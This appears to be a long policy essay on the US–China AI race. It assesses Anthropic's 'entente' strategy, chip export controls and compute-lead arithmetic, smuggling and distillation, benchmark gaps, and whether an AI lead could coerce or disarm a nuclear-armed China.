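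American officials have spoken much more plainly of a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. American officials who believe China is racing spend more and impose more restrictions. Chinese officials see this as a threat and respond, and their response convinces the Americans that they were right. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a partial precedent. Many Americans believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, when it had fewer. The United States built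 up its arsenal, and the Soviet Union later did the same.

There is little direct evidence of such a loop in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 said the Action Plan's opening line had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules, but this is one person's account. By Transformer's dating, American companies have been warning of a race since 2017, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's own evidence that China had still not joined it by 2025 weakens the case that such warnings are enough to make China race. He could reply that Chinese leaders would react only once American dominance seemed close, which is plausible but hard to test in advance.

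The fears began with Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, so American rhetoric did not invent the rivalry, although it may have exaggerated China's aims.

Experiments show that how a foreign country is described affects what people will support. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American adults about an imaginary country that was developing nuclear weapons. They told some that it was a democracy and others that it was not, and separately varied its trade, alliances and military strength. Support for a military strike was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy, largely because people found it less threatening and thought attacking it would be more immoral. Tomz and Weeks measured support for an attack, not for cooperation, and their subjects were ordinary citizens.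 Still, their result suggests that calling a rival an autocracy makes force more acceptable even if nothing else about the rival changes.

### Autocratic or aggressive

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, attacks the division of countries into democracies and autocracies. Autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, and Amodei himself says that the Chinese are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The essay argues that other countries should ask instead whether China is aggressive abroad. By that measure it considers the United States far worse, citing Vietnam, the wars after 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland by force. It also compares Amodei's entente with the alliances of 1914, which helped turn a local conflict into a world war.

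Greenland is an awkward example for Amodei because it belongs to Denmark, the kind of democracy he hopes will join the entente. But the essay goes too far when it calls the idea of a China threat "baseless". Beijing has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. China has also had less power to use abroad than the United States, so its record is a poor guide to how it would behave with overwhelming superiority. The same doubt applies to every country. The distinction between autocratic and aggressive states therefore doesn't show that China would be a safer winner, but it gives other countries a reason to prefer that no country wins.

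### Who gains from the story

The story of a race is also good for business. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls it "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds", and Transformer gives examples. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Scale AI and the software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won contracts, worth $249 million for Scale and up to $10 billion for Palantir. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy software, so none of this proves that the companies won their contracts because of the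 story.

Companies have used the same story to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Altman asking the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Chip companies and their customers draw opposite conclusions from the race, each in line with their own business interests. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei said selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". At the same event, Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology. AMD sells chips, while Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese companies that export controls hold back. Shultz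 (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, likewise calls distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a threat to national security.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues more broadly that companies keep investment flowing by promising that AGI is always just ahead, and that warnings of catastrophe help them by making AI sound all-powerful. It points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, a $1 billion American government program, funded partly out of fear of Japan, that failed by its own standards. The comparison was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because AI has since improved much faster than the institute expected.

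Anthropic has two good answers. The first is that it gave up revenue by barring Chinese-owned customers in September 2025. The company had said that its revenue was running at over $5 billion a year that August, so a loss in the low hundreds of millions was perhaps 2 to 6% of sales. The sacrifice was real, but Anthropic could afford it, since investors had just valued the company at $183 billion.

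Anthropic's record on regulation is better evidence, because the company has opposed what critics complain about, the use of the race as an argument against regulation. In 2024 it told California's governor that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. The next year, a trade group defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as "important in the race against China", and Amodei publicly argued against the ban. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Even Shultz concedes that Amodei is better on regulation than his rivals.

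Lindsay suspects a self-interested motive here too, since safety rules can keep out smaller competitors. That can happen, but SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. And if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as proof of self-interest, the charge applies to sincere and cynical companies alike.

In a 2023 pitch quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic's interest in attracting investors doesn't settle whether the claim is true, but it is a reason to check it. The entente strategy relies on a similar idea about countries. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind the best American ones.

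## Can chip export controls hold a lead long enough?

A lead of a few months helps the coalition only if it can turn that lead into military superiority before China catches up. Amodei relies mainly on export controls to gain that time, but he does not say how much the coalition needs. Suppose the coalition reaches a given level of AI capability L months before China. It then needs A months to turn that AI into working weapons, and China needs B months once it reaches the same level. The coalition will then have the weapons L + B − A months before China.

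If the coalition and China take equally long to turn AI advances into weapons, an eight-month lead in AI becomes an eight-month lead in weapons, however long that takes. If the coalition needs 24 months and China, with its larger industrial base, needs 18, the lead shrinks to two months. If China needs only 12, it gets the weapons first. The coalition must also keep its AI lead from shrinking, or China will match each generation of weapons sooner than the last.

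A short lead is most valuable in hacking, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. But Anthropic applies the same estimate to drone swarms, even though the drones have to be built first.

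Most measurements of the gap in 2026 fall between four and nine months. The three-year lead in Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen would be at least four times as long.

### From compute to months

If one side has R times as much compute as the other, and compute grows g-fold a year, the first side's lead in compute is

ln R / ln g years.

The follower has 1/R of the leader's present compute. The leader had that amount T years ago, when its compute was smaller by a factor of g^T. Setting g^T equal to R and taking logarithms gives the formula. If g is 4, the lead is about 1.7 years when R is 10 and about 0.8 years when R is 3. A three-year lead requires R to be 4 × 4 × 4, or 64.

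The compute used in the largest training runs grew roughly fourfold a year in the decade to 2024. That rate is consistent with the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years.

The formula measures how long ago the leader had the compute that the follower has now. An estimate of how long China will take to reach America's present level has to use the future growth of Chinese compute as g. If the ratio is 10 and China can only double its compute each year, it will need 3.3 years. Controls that slow the growth of Chinese compute can therefore lengthen the lead for years before the effect is obvious in a comparison of current models.

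### Why the lead in models is shorter

A Chinese lab with the compute an American lab had 20 months ago can build a better model than the American lab did then, because it can use methods discovered since. These methods spread as researchers publish papers, change jobs and guess how a rival's product works.

If better methods make each unit of compute *a* times as effective every year, and every new method reaches China immediately, the lead in models is ln *R* / ln (*g* × *a*). Amodei guesses that the cost of a given capability falls by three quarters a year, which makes *a* equal to 4. If *g* is also 4, leaked methods cut the lead in half.

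| US compute as a multiple of China's | Lead in compute | Lead in models if methods leak at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 31 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 64 | 36 months | 18 months |

This calculation is rough, but it explains why a country with about nine times China's compute has a lead of well under a year. It also suggests that chip controls alone cannot produce Amodei's three-year lead. If methods leaked immediately, the United States would need about 4,000 times China's compute to hold that lead. The coalition would also have to keep its research secret, which is difficult for companies that sell their models to the public and hire from each other.

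Distillation shortens the lead further, because the follower copies some of the results of the leader's training as well as its methods. Open models also help the follower, since any lab with enough chips can study the published weights and train them further. The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese labs now get much of this benefit from one another's models.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capability into what it can produce by itself and what it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. They would rather know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Two Chinese labs could be the same number of months behind today, but one that depended heavily on distillation would have to slow down too, since it would soon have nothing better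 to copy, while one with its own methods and chips would keep going.

### What extra compute can still do

With a tenfold advantage in compute, the United States could have ten million AI copies designing weapons while China had one million, even if its models were no better than China's. Newer chips also run each copy faster. The compute advantage matters most for work that many copies can do in parallel, such as searching for software flaws, and less for work that has to wait for a factory or a field test.

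Compute also speeds up research. Anthropic argues that labs with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods, and that this effect will grow as AI does more of the research. If Parrack is right that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, the same relationship implies that ten times the compute makes it a little over three times as fast. This large advantage lasts only as long as the discoveries stay secret.

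### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The American controls have become broader over time, with some sharp reversals:

- **Before 2022.** The first Trump administration urged the Netherlands not to sell China extreme ultraviolet machines. It also restricted sales to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.
- **October 2022.** The Biden administration stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them.
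- **October 2023.** It closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the new limits.
- **December 2024.** It restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.
- **April to August 2025.** The second Trump administration blocked the H20, changed its mind in July, and then arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. In May the administration also dropped the diffusion rule, with its three tiers of countries.
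- **December 2025 and January 2026.** Chhabra told the Senate on 2 December that the administration should refuse to sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip. Six days later Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. In January the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.
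- **November 2026.** The Commerce Department restricted sales to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

The November rule deals with Chinese companies' use of rented American chips abroad, which Anthropic had complained about in May. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and chip exporters must now investigate who owns and controls their customers. Sellers also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. The rule took effect on 19 November and gave companies with pending or continuing sales 90 days to get the licences.

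Congress has moved more slowly. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control remote access to chips, but by May the Senate had not passed it. The MATCH bill would press allies to adopt America's limits on chip-making tools. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it among the measures to come on 4 December. OVERWATCH would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. A House committee approved it in January 2026, and it was still pending when Amodei endorsed it in June. The Chip Security bill, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location.

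A strategy that needs years of steady pressure is vulnerable to this kind of politics. The White House has changed its policy on particular chips within months. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that officials were still divided over chip sales when the November rule appeared. An administration that treats the controls as negotiable could lose more of the lead in one negotiation than through a year of smuggling.

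### How much compute China has

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected how much compute the United States and China would each add in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington also allowed large sales of a chip that Nvidia wanted to export, the ratio would fall to about 2. By the compute formula, smuggling shortens the lead by about ten months, and the sales would shorten it by another 14.

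Those ratios cover only new chips, not the ones each country already had. Other estimates of the American advantage are similar. Parrack puts it at nine to one, and Anthropic cites a study that expects about eleven to one if Washington tightens its controls. The ratio between individual labs is lower because several American companies split their country's chips. Parrack puts the ratio between a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart at 3.5 to one. If methods leak immediately, that implies a lead in models of about five months, close to what evaluators have measured.

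China's own production is small. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Based on Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, an analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still be growing quickly. If Nvidia's total quadrupled between those years, a fall from 4% to 2% would mean that Huawei's had doubled.

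Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies' output was probably larger "by two orders of magnitude". Multiplying the two gives a ratio of about 400 to 1, while Anthropic's own figure of 4% implies 25 to 1. Adding Google's and Amazon's chips would raise the lower ratio, but hardly to 400, so the estimate from May is safer.

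China has difficulty making more AI chips for two main reasons. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's AI chips, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest circuits in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Chinese companies also cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so slow memory limits even a good processor. If memory is the scarcer part, new processor factories will not help much until China can make more memory too.

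### What gets past the controls

American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the total far higher, estimating that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips.

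Part of their evidence comes from public trade records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Most of that gap could come from legal trade through other countries, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. The category also includes ordinary servers. The prices are stronger evidence of smuggling. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of machines full of AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells detailed versions of these data, so it gains from public interest in smuggling, but anyone can check the trade records.

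If the estimate is roughly right, Amodei overestimated in January 2025 how hard it would be to hide $10 billion of trade. The trade left traces, as he expected, but continued anyway. The agency that enforces the controls had only about $50 million a year to spend on chip controls, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Chinese companies could instead rent American chips legally. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The November rule seems to have had an immediate effect there. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four countries in the region, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. They add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

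The effect of distillation is harder to measure. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) looked for signs of distillation in Chinese models' test scores. Between August and October 2025, leading Chinese labs' scores began to rise faster than American labs' scores, even though the American labs had more compute. Distillation could explain this, but catching up is also easier than leading, and the analyst had picked the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

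In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tightened limits on using their models' answers to train other models (EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026)). If Chinese progress slows noticeably in 2027, analysts will have trouble separating the effect of those limits from that of the November chip rule.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best way to measure the gap in months is to give Chinese and American models the same tests and find when an American model first matched the score of today's best Chinese model. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests and gives more weight to harder ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI standards centre, uses its own set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute measured only hacking ability, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the results.

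| Measured by | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK institute, from Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index |
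| Ahmed | Best Chinese models, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open model, on 16 July 2026. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought it could narrow the gap with American models to weeks. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. But that index gives more than half its weight to coding and tasks for AI agents, where K3 was strongest. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind an American model that was seven months old. An early British and American assessment also found it well behind in exploiting software flaws.

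The evidence from the most recent Chinese release, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also mixed. It reached the level of an American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but it was still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis's index.

Percentages can make the gap between US and Chinese models look smaller than it is. When two models both score above 90% on a test, the last few points may represent the hardest problems and several months of work. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% (Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026)). Bloomberg Intelligence reported 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily reported 3% in October.

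The gap also shrinks with each Chinese release and grows with each American one, so a single month's gap is a poor guide to the trend. Comparisons of public models may understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before any outside partner, and companies may hold back their strongest models for much longer.

The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that open models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, or eight points on its index. At the pace it had measured for the frontier since September 2024, 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. The frontier has probably sped up, so a four-month lag now means a larger gap in ability than it used to.

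For military purposes, the time China will need to reach America's present level matters more than the backward-looking gap of about five months. In July scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it. A projection for all the leading Chinese labs together was 11 months. Both estimates are longer than the backward-looking gap but far shorter than three years.

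### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

*2028* describes two ways the competition could turn out. In the first, the United States and its allies stop most smuggling, prevent Chinese labs from renting restricted chips abroad, tighten controls on chip-making tools and disrupt distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing.

In the second, Washington leaves the gaps in its export controls open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China compensates by using them more widely in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres around the world. They can export Chinese chips because smuggled, rented and licensed American chips meet much of the demand in China.

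Anthropic argues that American policy will decide between these futures, because Washington can still change how easily China gets American chips and models. The calculations above partly support this. An elevenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 21 months, which is within Anthropic's range. But if methods leak immediately, the lead in models is only about ten months, so the United States would have to protect its research as well as its chips. Anthropic's proposals on distillation would help, but they would not stop researchers from changing jobs or rivals from guessing how a model works.

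Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who call a chip shortage their main problem. One said that the effect of supplying export-controlled American chips would be "huge, really huge". Executives who hope to buy more chips have a reason to emphasize the shortage, but they also have a reason to play it down to reassure investors, so their statements probably reflect a real shortage.

Anthropic's paper leaves out some plausible futures. China might stay close even if the United States tightened every control, because methods continue to leak. China might also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths and magnets, and Chhabra complains that Chinese officials ration them to American buyers through licences. A future president could relax the chip controls to get those materials. Even the best outcome in the paper gives the United States a lead of at most two years, a year less than the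 gap in Amodei's comparison.

### The argument for selling chips

Nvidia's main argument is that the controls create the competitor they are supposed to hold back. Chinese companies would prefer Nvidia's chips, which are better and come with software that developers already know. Without access to those chips, they have to buy from Huawei, which funds its next generation of chips. Their engineers also fix problems in Huawei's software, and other countries may eventually buy the improved products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He wanted the world's developers, including China's, to keep building on American technology.

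Anthropic answers that Beijing began its major chip programmes years before 2022 and that China's chipmakers remain far behind. Astral Codex Ten adds that China would continue to develop its own chips even if it could buy Nvidia's. Beijing's reaction to the H20 supports this, since a government that wanted to rely on American chips would not have told companies to avoid them. But this does not fully answer Nvidia, because even if China's government wanted its own chips all along, its AI companies had little reason to buy them before the controls.

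Whether export controls make sense depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. Astral Codex Ten expects China's chip shortage to last until the 2030s. If Amodei is right that powerful AI is a year or two away, a lead in 2028 matters far more than a stronger Huawei in 2035. If powerful AI takes until the late 2030s, the controls could help China become self-sufficient in chips just when a lead matters most.

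A more cautious argument for selling chips to China is that a modest lead is safer. Chip independence is one of several priorities for Beijing, and a very large American lead might make it the top one. Astral Codex Ten finds it strange to keep the lead small now so that it can be bigger later. Keeping the lead small makes more sense as a way to reduce the risk of sabotage, but someone who supports it for that reason should also reject the goal of military superiority.

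Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants access to the Chinese market, which Huang has valued at $50 billion. The American government would receive a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales, which gives it a reason to approve them. Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors cannot bid for the chips it needs. Huawei probably gains the most from the controls, because they remove its strongest competitor from its home market. If the controls last, Huawei will earn more even as Chinese AI labs fall behind.

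### What to look for by 2028

These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they would make it harder for either side to claim success whatever happened:

| Evidence at the end of 2028 | The controls worked | The controls failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models on the same tests | At least 12 months | Under 6 months |
| American compute compared with China's, including smuggled and rented chips | More than 10 times as much | Less than 3 times as much |
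| Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's | 2% or less | More than 10% |
| Shipments to China of servers priced like AI machines | Close to none | As many as in 2026, perhaps by new routes |

Some combinations of rows would be more informative than any single row. If the United States had more than ten times China's compute but its models were still only five months ahead, the controls would have restricted chips without securing the lead, most likely because methods had leaked. If China had obtained a large share of the world's best chips through smuggling or licensed sales, a short American lead would mean that Washington had never really enforced the policy. If Huawei had reached 10% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia's warning would look much more credible.

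Even if the controls had worked perfectly, the gap could also be narrow because American companies had slowed down for safety, as Amodei now wants. Evaluators should also measure how quickly Chinese labs were improving and whether they slowed down when American companies did.

Amodei's plan also requires that, by 2028, American or allied forces be using weapons or defences that the lead made possible and that China cannot yet match.

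## Could an AI lead coerce a nuclear-armed state?

A coalition with weapons that China could not match would be hard to attack. But Amodei's 2024 plan also requires rivals to "give up competing with democracies". China would have to choose to do that, and it could answer a threat with nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence, compellence and the promise behind a threat

In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat. Deterrence aims to prevent an act, while compellence, a word he coined, aims to make another state act or give something up. Schelling explains in the chapter "The Art of Commitment" why compellence is usually harder. A state that wants to deter can announce what it will do, prepare, and wait. Its rival complies by doing nothing and can claim it never meant to attack. A state that wants to compel has to set a deadline and often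 has to start doing harm, and its rival must back down publicly.

Schelling also distinguished coercion from brute force, in which a state takes what it wants without the victim's cooperation. The coalition's planned chip controls are closest to brute force, since they slow China down whether or not Beijing agrees. Protecting members from attack is deterrence, while making China stop competing or give up AI-powered repression is compellence.

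A threat must also come with a promise not to carry it out if the victim complies. If a robber is going to shoot anyway, his victim has no reason to hand over the money. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that "the victim has to know what is wanted" and may need to be sure of what is not wanted.

A little arithmetic shows how the threat and the promise work together. Suppose the coalition threatens China with damage D. China thinks there is a chance t that the coalition will carry out the threat if it refuses, and a chance h that the coalition will harm it just as badly even if it complies. Complying also has a cost of its own, K. Refusing then costs China t × D on average, and complying costs K + h × D. China does better to comply only if

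(t − h) × D > K.

With D at 10 and K at 3, four cases look like this:

| Case | t | h | (t − h) × D | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat and promise | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | Yes |
| Same threat, doubtful promise | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | No |
| Stronger coalition that nobody can hold to its word | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | No |
| Believable promise, but the coalition fears retaliation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | No |

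Military superiority makes the threat more believable, but it can weaken the promise to leave a compliant state alone just as much. Amodei's promise is weak because he never defined "competing" and later wanted to undermine autocracies from within. Aschenbrenner at least promised not to interfere in China's affairs. Under either plan, a country would also lose a lot by complying, because giving up frontier AI would leave it less able to resist the next demand.

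### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. This period is the closest historical precedent for the lead Amodei wants. Coercion should have been easier then than it would be against China now, because the Soviets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

| Dispute | What Washington wanted | What happened |
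|---|---|---|
| Romania and Bulgaria, 1945 | More representative governments | Moscow agreed to add a few opposition ministers, and the communists kept control |
| Iran, 1946 | Withdrawal of Soviet troops | They left in May, after Iran promised an oil concession that its parliament later rejected |
| Turkish Straits, 1946 | No Soviet bases | Moscow dropped its demand after the United States sent warships |
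| Atomic weapons, 1946 | Soviet consent to the Baruch Plan for international control | Moscow refused and continued its own bomb project |
| Berlin, 1948–49 | An end to the Soviet blockade | Stalin lifted it after 11 months, when an airlift had defeated its purpose |

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to London in September 1945 hoping that the atomic bomb would strengthen his hand over Eastern Europe. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. The Soviet withdrawal from Iran in 1946 is the best candidate for successful compellence. President Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one, and Iran's diplomacy and pressure at the United Nations could also explain the withdrawal. During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though they lacked the equipment to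 carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces did not shoot down the airlift's planes, which may have been a success for deterrence.

Washington got so little partly because its arsenal was small. It had parts for about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, and only about 30 aircraft that could drop them. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Washington also wanted concessions in the region that mattered most to Stalin's security. The historian David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb for intimidation and decided to be stubborn to avoid looking weak. Holloway thinks the monopoly made Stalin more careful about starting a war but less willing to compromise.

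Public opinion and fear of another war also held American leaders back. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in an interview published by 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that these leaders did not believe the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack.

A supporter of the entente strategy could fairly object to the comparison, because the coalition would have much more than a few dozen bombs. Superior drones, cyberweapons and factories would let it threaten limited harm, which is a more believable threat than destroying Moscow. But the American nuclear monopoly also lasted only four years, less than American intelligence had expected, and the attempt to exploit it gave Stalin another reason to end it quickly.

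### Two statistical studies that disagree

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and states without nuclear weapons nearly a third of the time. Nuclear powers may have done worse because they made harder demands, but Sechser and Fuhrmann found no advantage from having nuclear weapons after trying to allow for this.

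They explain the result with two conditions. A demand is more likely to succeed if the state making it could seize what it wants by force, and if it could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they destroy territory rather than capture it and bring condemnation or retaliation on the user. AI-enabled weapons might better meet the first, since precise drones could take territory and hackers could disable a data centre without killing anyone. But carrying out a serious threat against China would still risk nuclear war.

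In the same year Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He analyzed 52 observations of one nuclear-armed state facing another in a crisis. States with the larger arsenal achieved their goals a little over half the time, and those with the smaller one about one time in six. Kroenig argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run greater risks, so its opponent backs down first.

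Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that Kroenig counts a state as winning whether it forced a concession or merely kept what it had, so his result could come from deterrence. His 52 observations also come from only about 20 crises, with each pair of states counted twice, once from each side. Kroenig can answer that most of the threats in their larger study did not involve two nuclear powers, so it is a poor guide to what superiority does when both sides have the bomb. Neither dataset contains many cases like a confrontation between the United States and China.

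The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a clear case of compellence between nuclear powers. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba at a time when the United States had several times as many warheads. President Kennedy made one specific demand, and in return he promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kroenig's account stresses the American advantage in warheads, while Schelling's stresses Kennedy's promises, and the outcome fits both. The entente strategy's demand that rivals "give up competing" is far larger and vaguer than Kennedy's demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles.

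A larger nuclear arsenal is not enough to win major concessions from another nuclear-armed state. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and China about 600, yet the United States is not getting such concessions from China.

### Leverage over a state that can still retaliate

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually won. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

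By this reasoning, a coalition with an AI lead might win a dispute over something China values little, but would struggle to win one over Taiwan, the survival of the Communist Party or China's ability to defend itself. The demand to stop competing in AI probably belongs with these vital interests if Beijing believes what Amodei says about the technology.

Amodei gives two reasons why even a working nuclear arsenal might not protect its owner. A government could be unwilling to start a nuclear war over a drone swarm, even one with a good chance of conquering the country. An attacker might also use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country so gradually that its government never had a clear moment to retaliate. Both reasons are more convincing for small steps than for large demands. Beijing probably would not use nuclear weapons over one disabled data centre, but an ultimatum to stop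 building frontier AI would give it a clear moment to retaliate.

### Could AI disarm China?

The coalition would have much more leverage if China lacked a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with weapons that survived it. An attacker could try to destroy all of China's nuclear weapons, cut the communications needed to launch them, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

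In January 2026, Amodei gave three ways AI might defeat the nuclear deterrent: it could find and strike submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He was describing a danger to democracies and recommended that they make their own forces more secure. He did not propose disarming China. But if an autocracy's AI could do these things to the United States, an American lead in AI could threaten China in the same way.

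The attacker has to be almost perfect. Suppose China had 300 separate launchers and the attacker had the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

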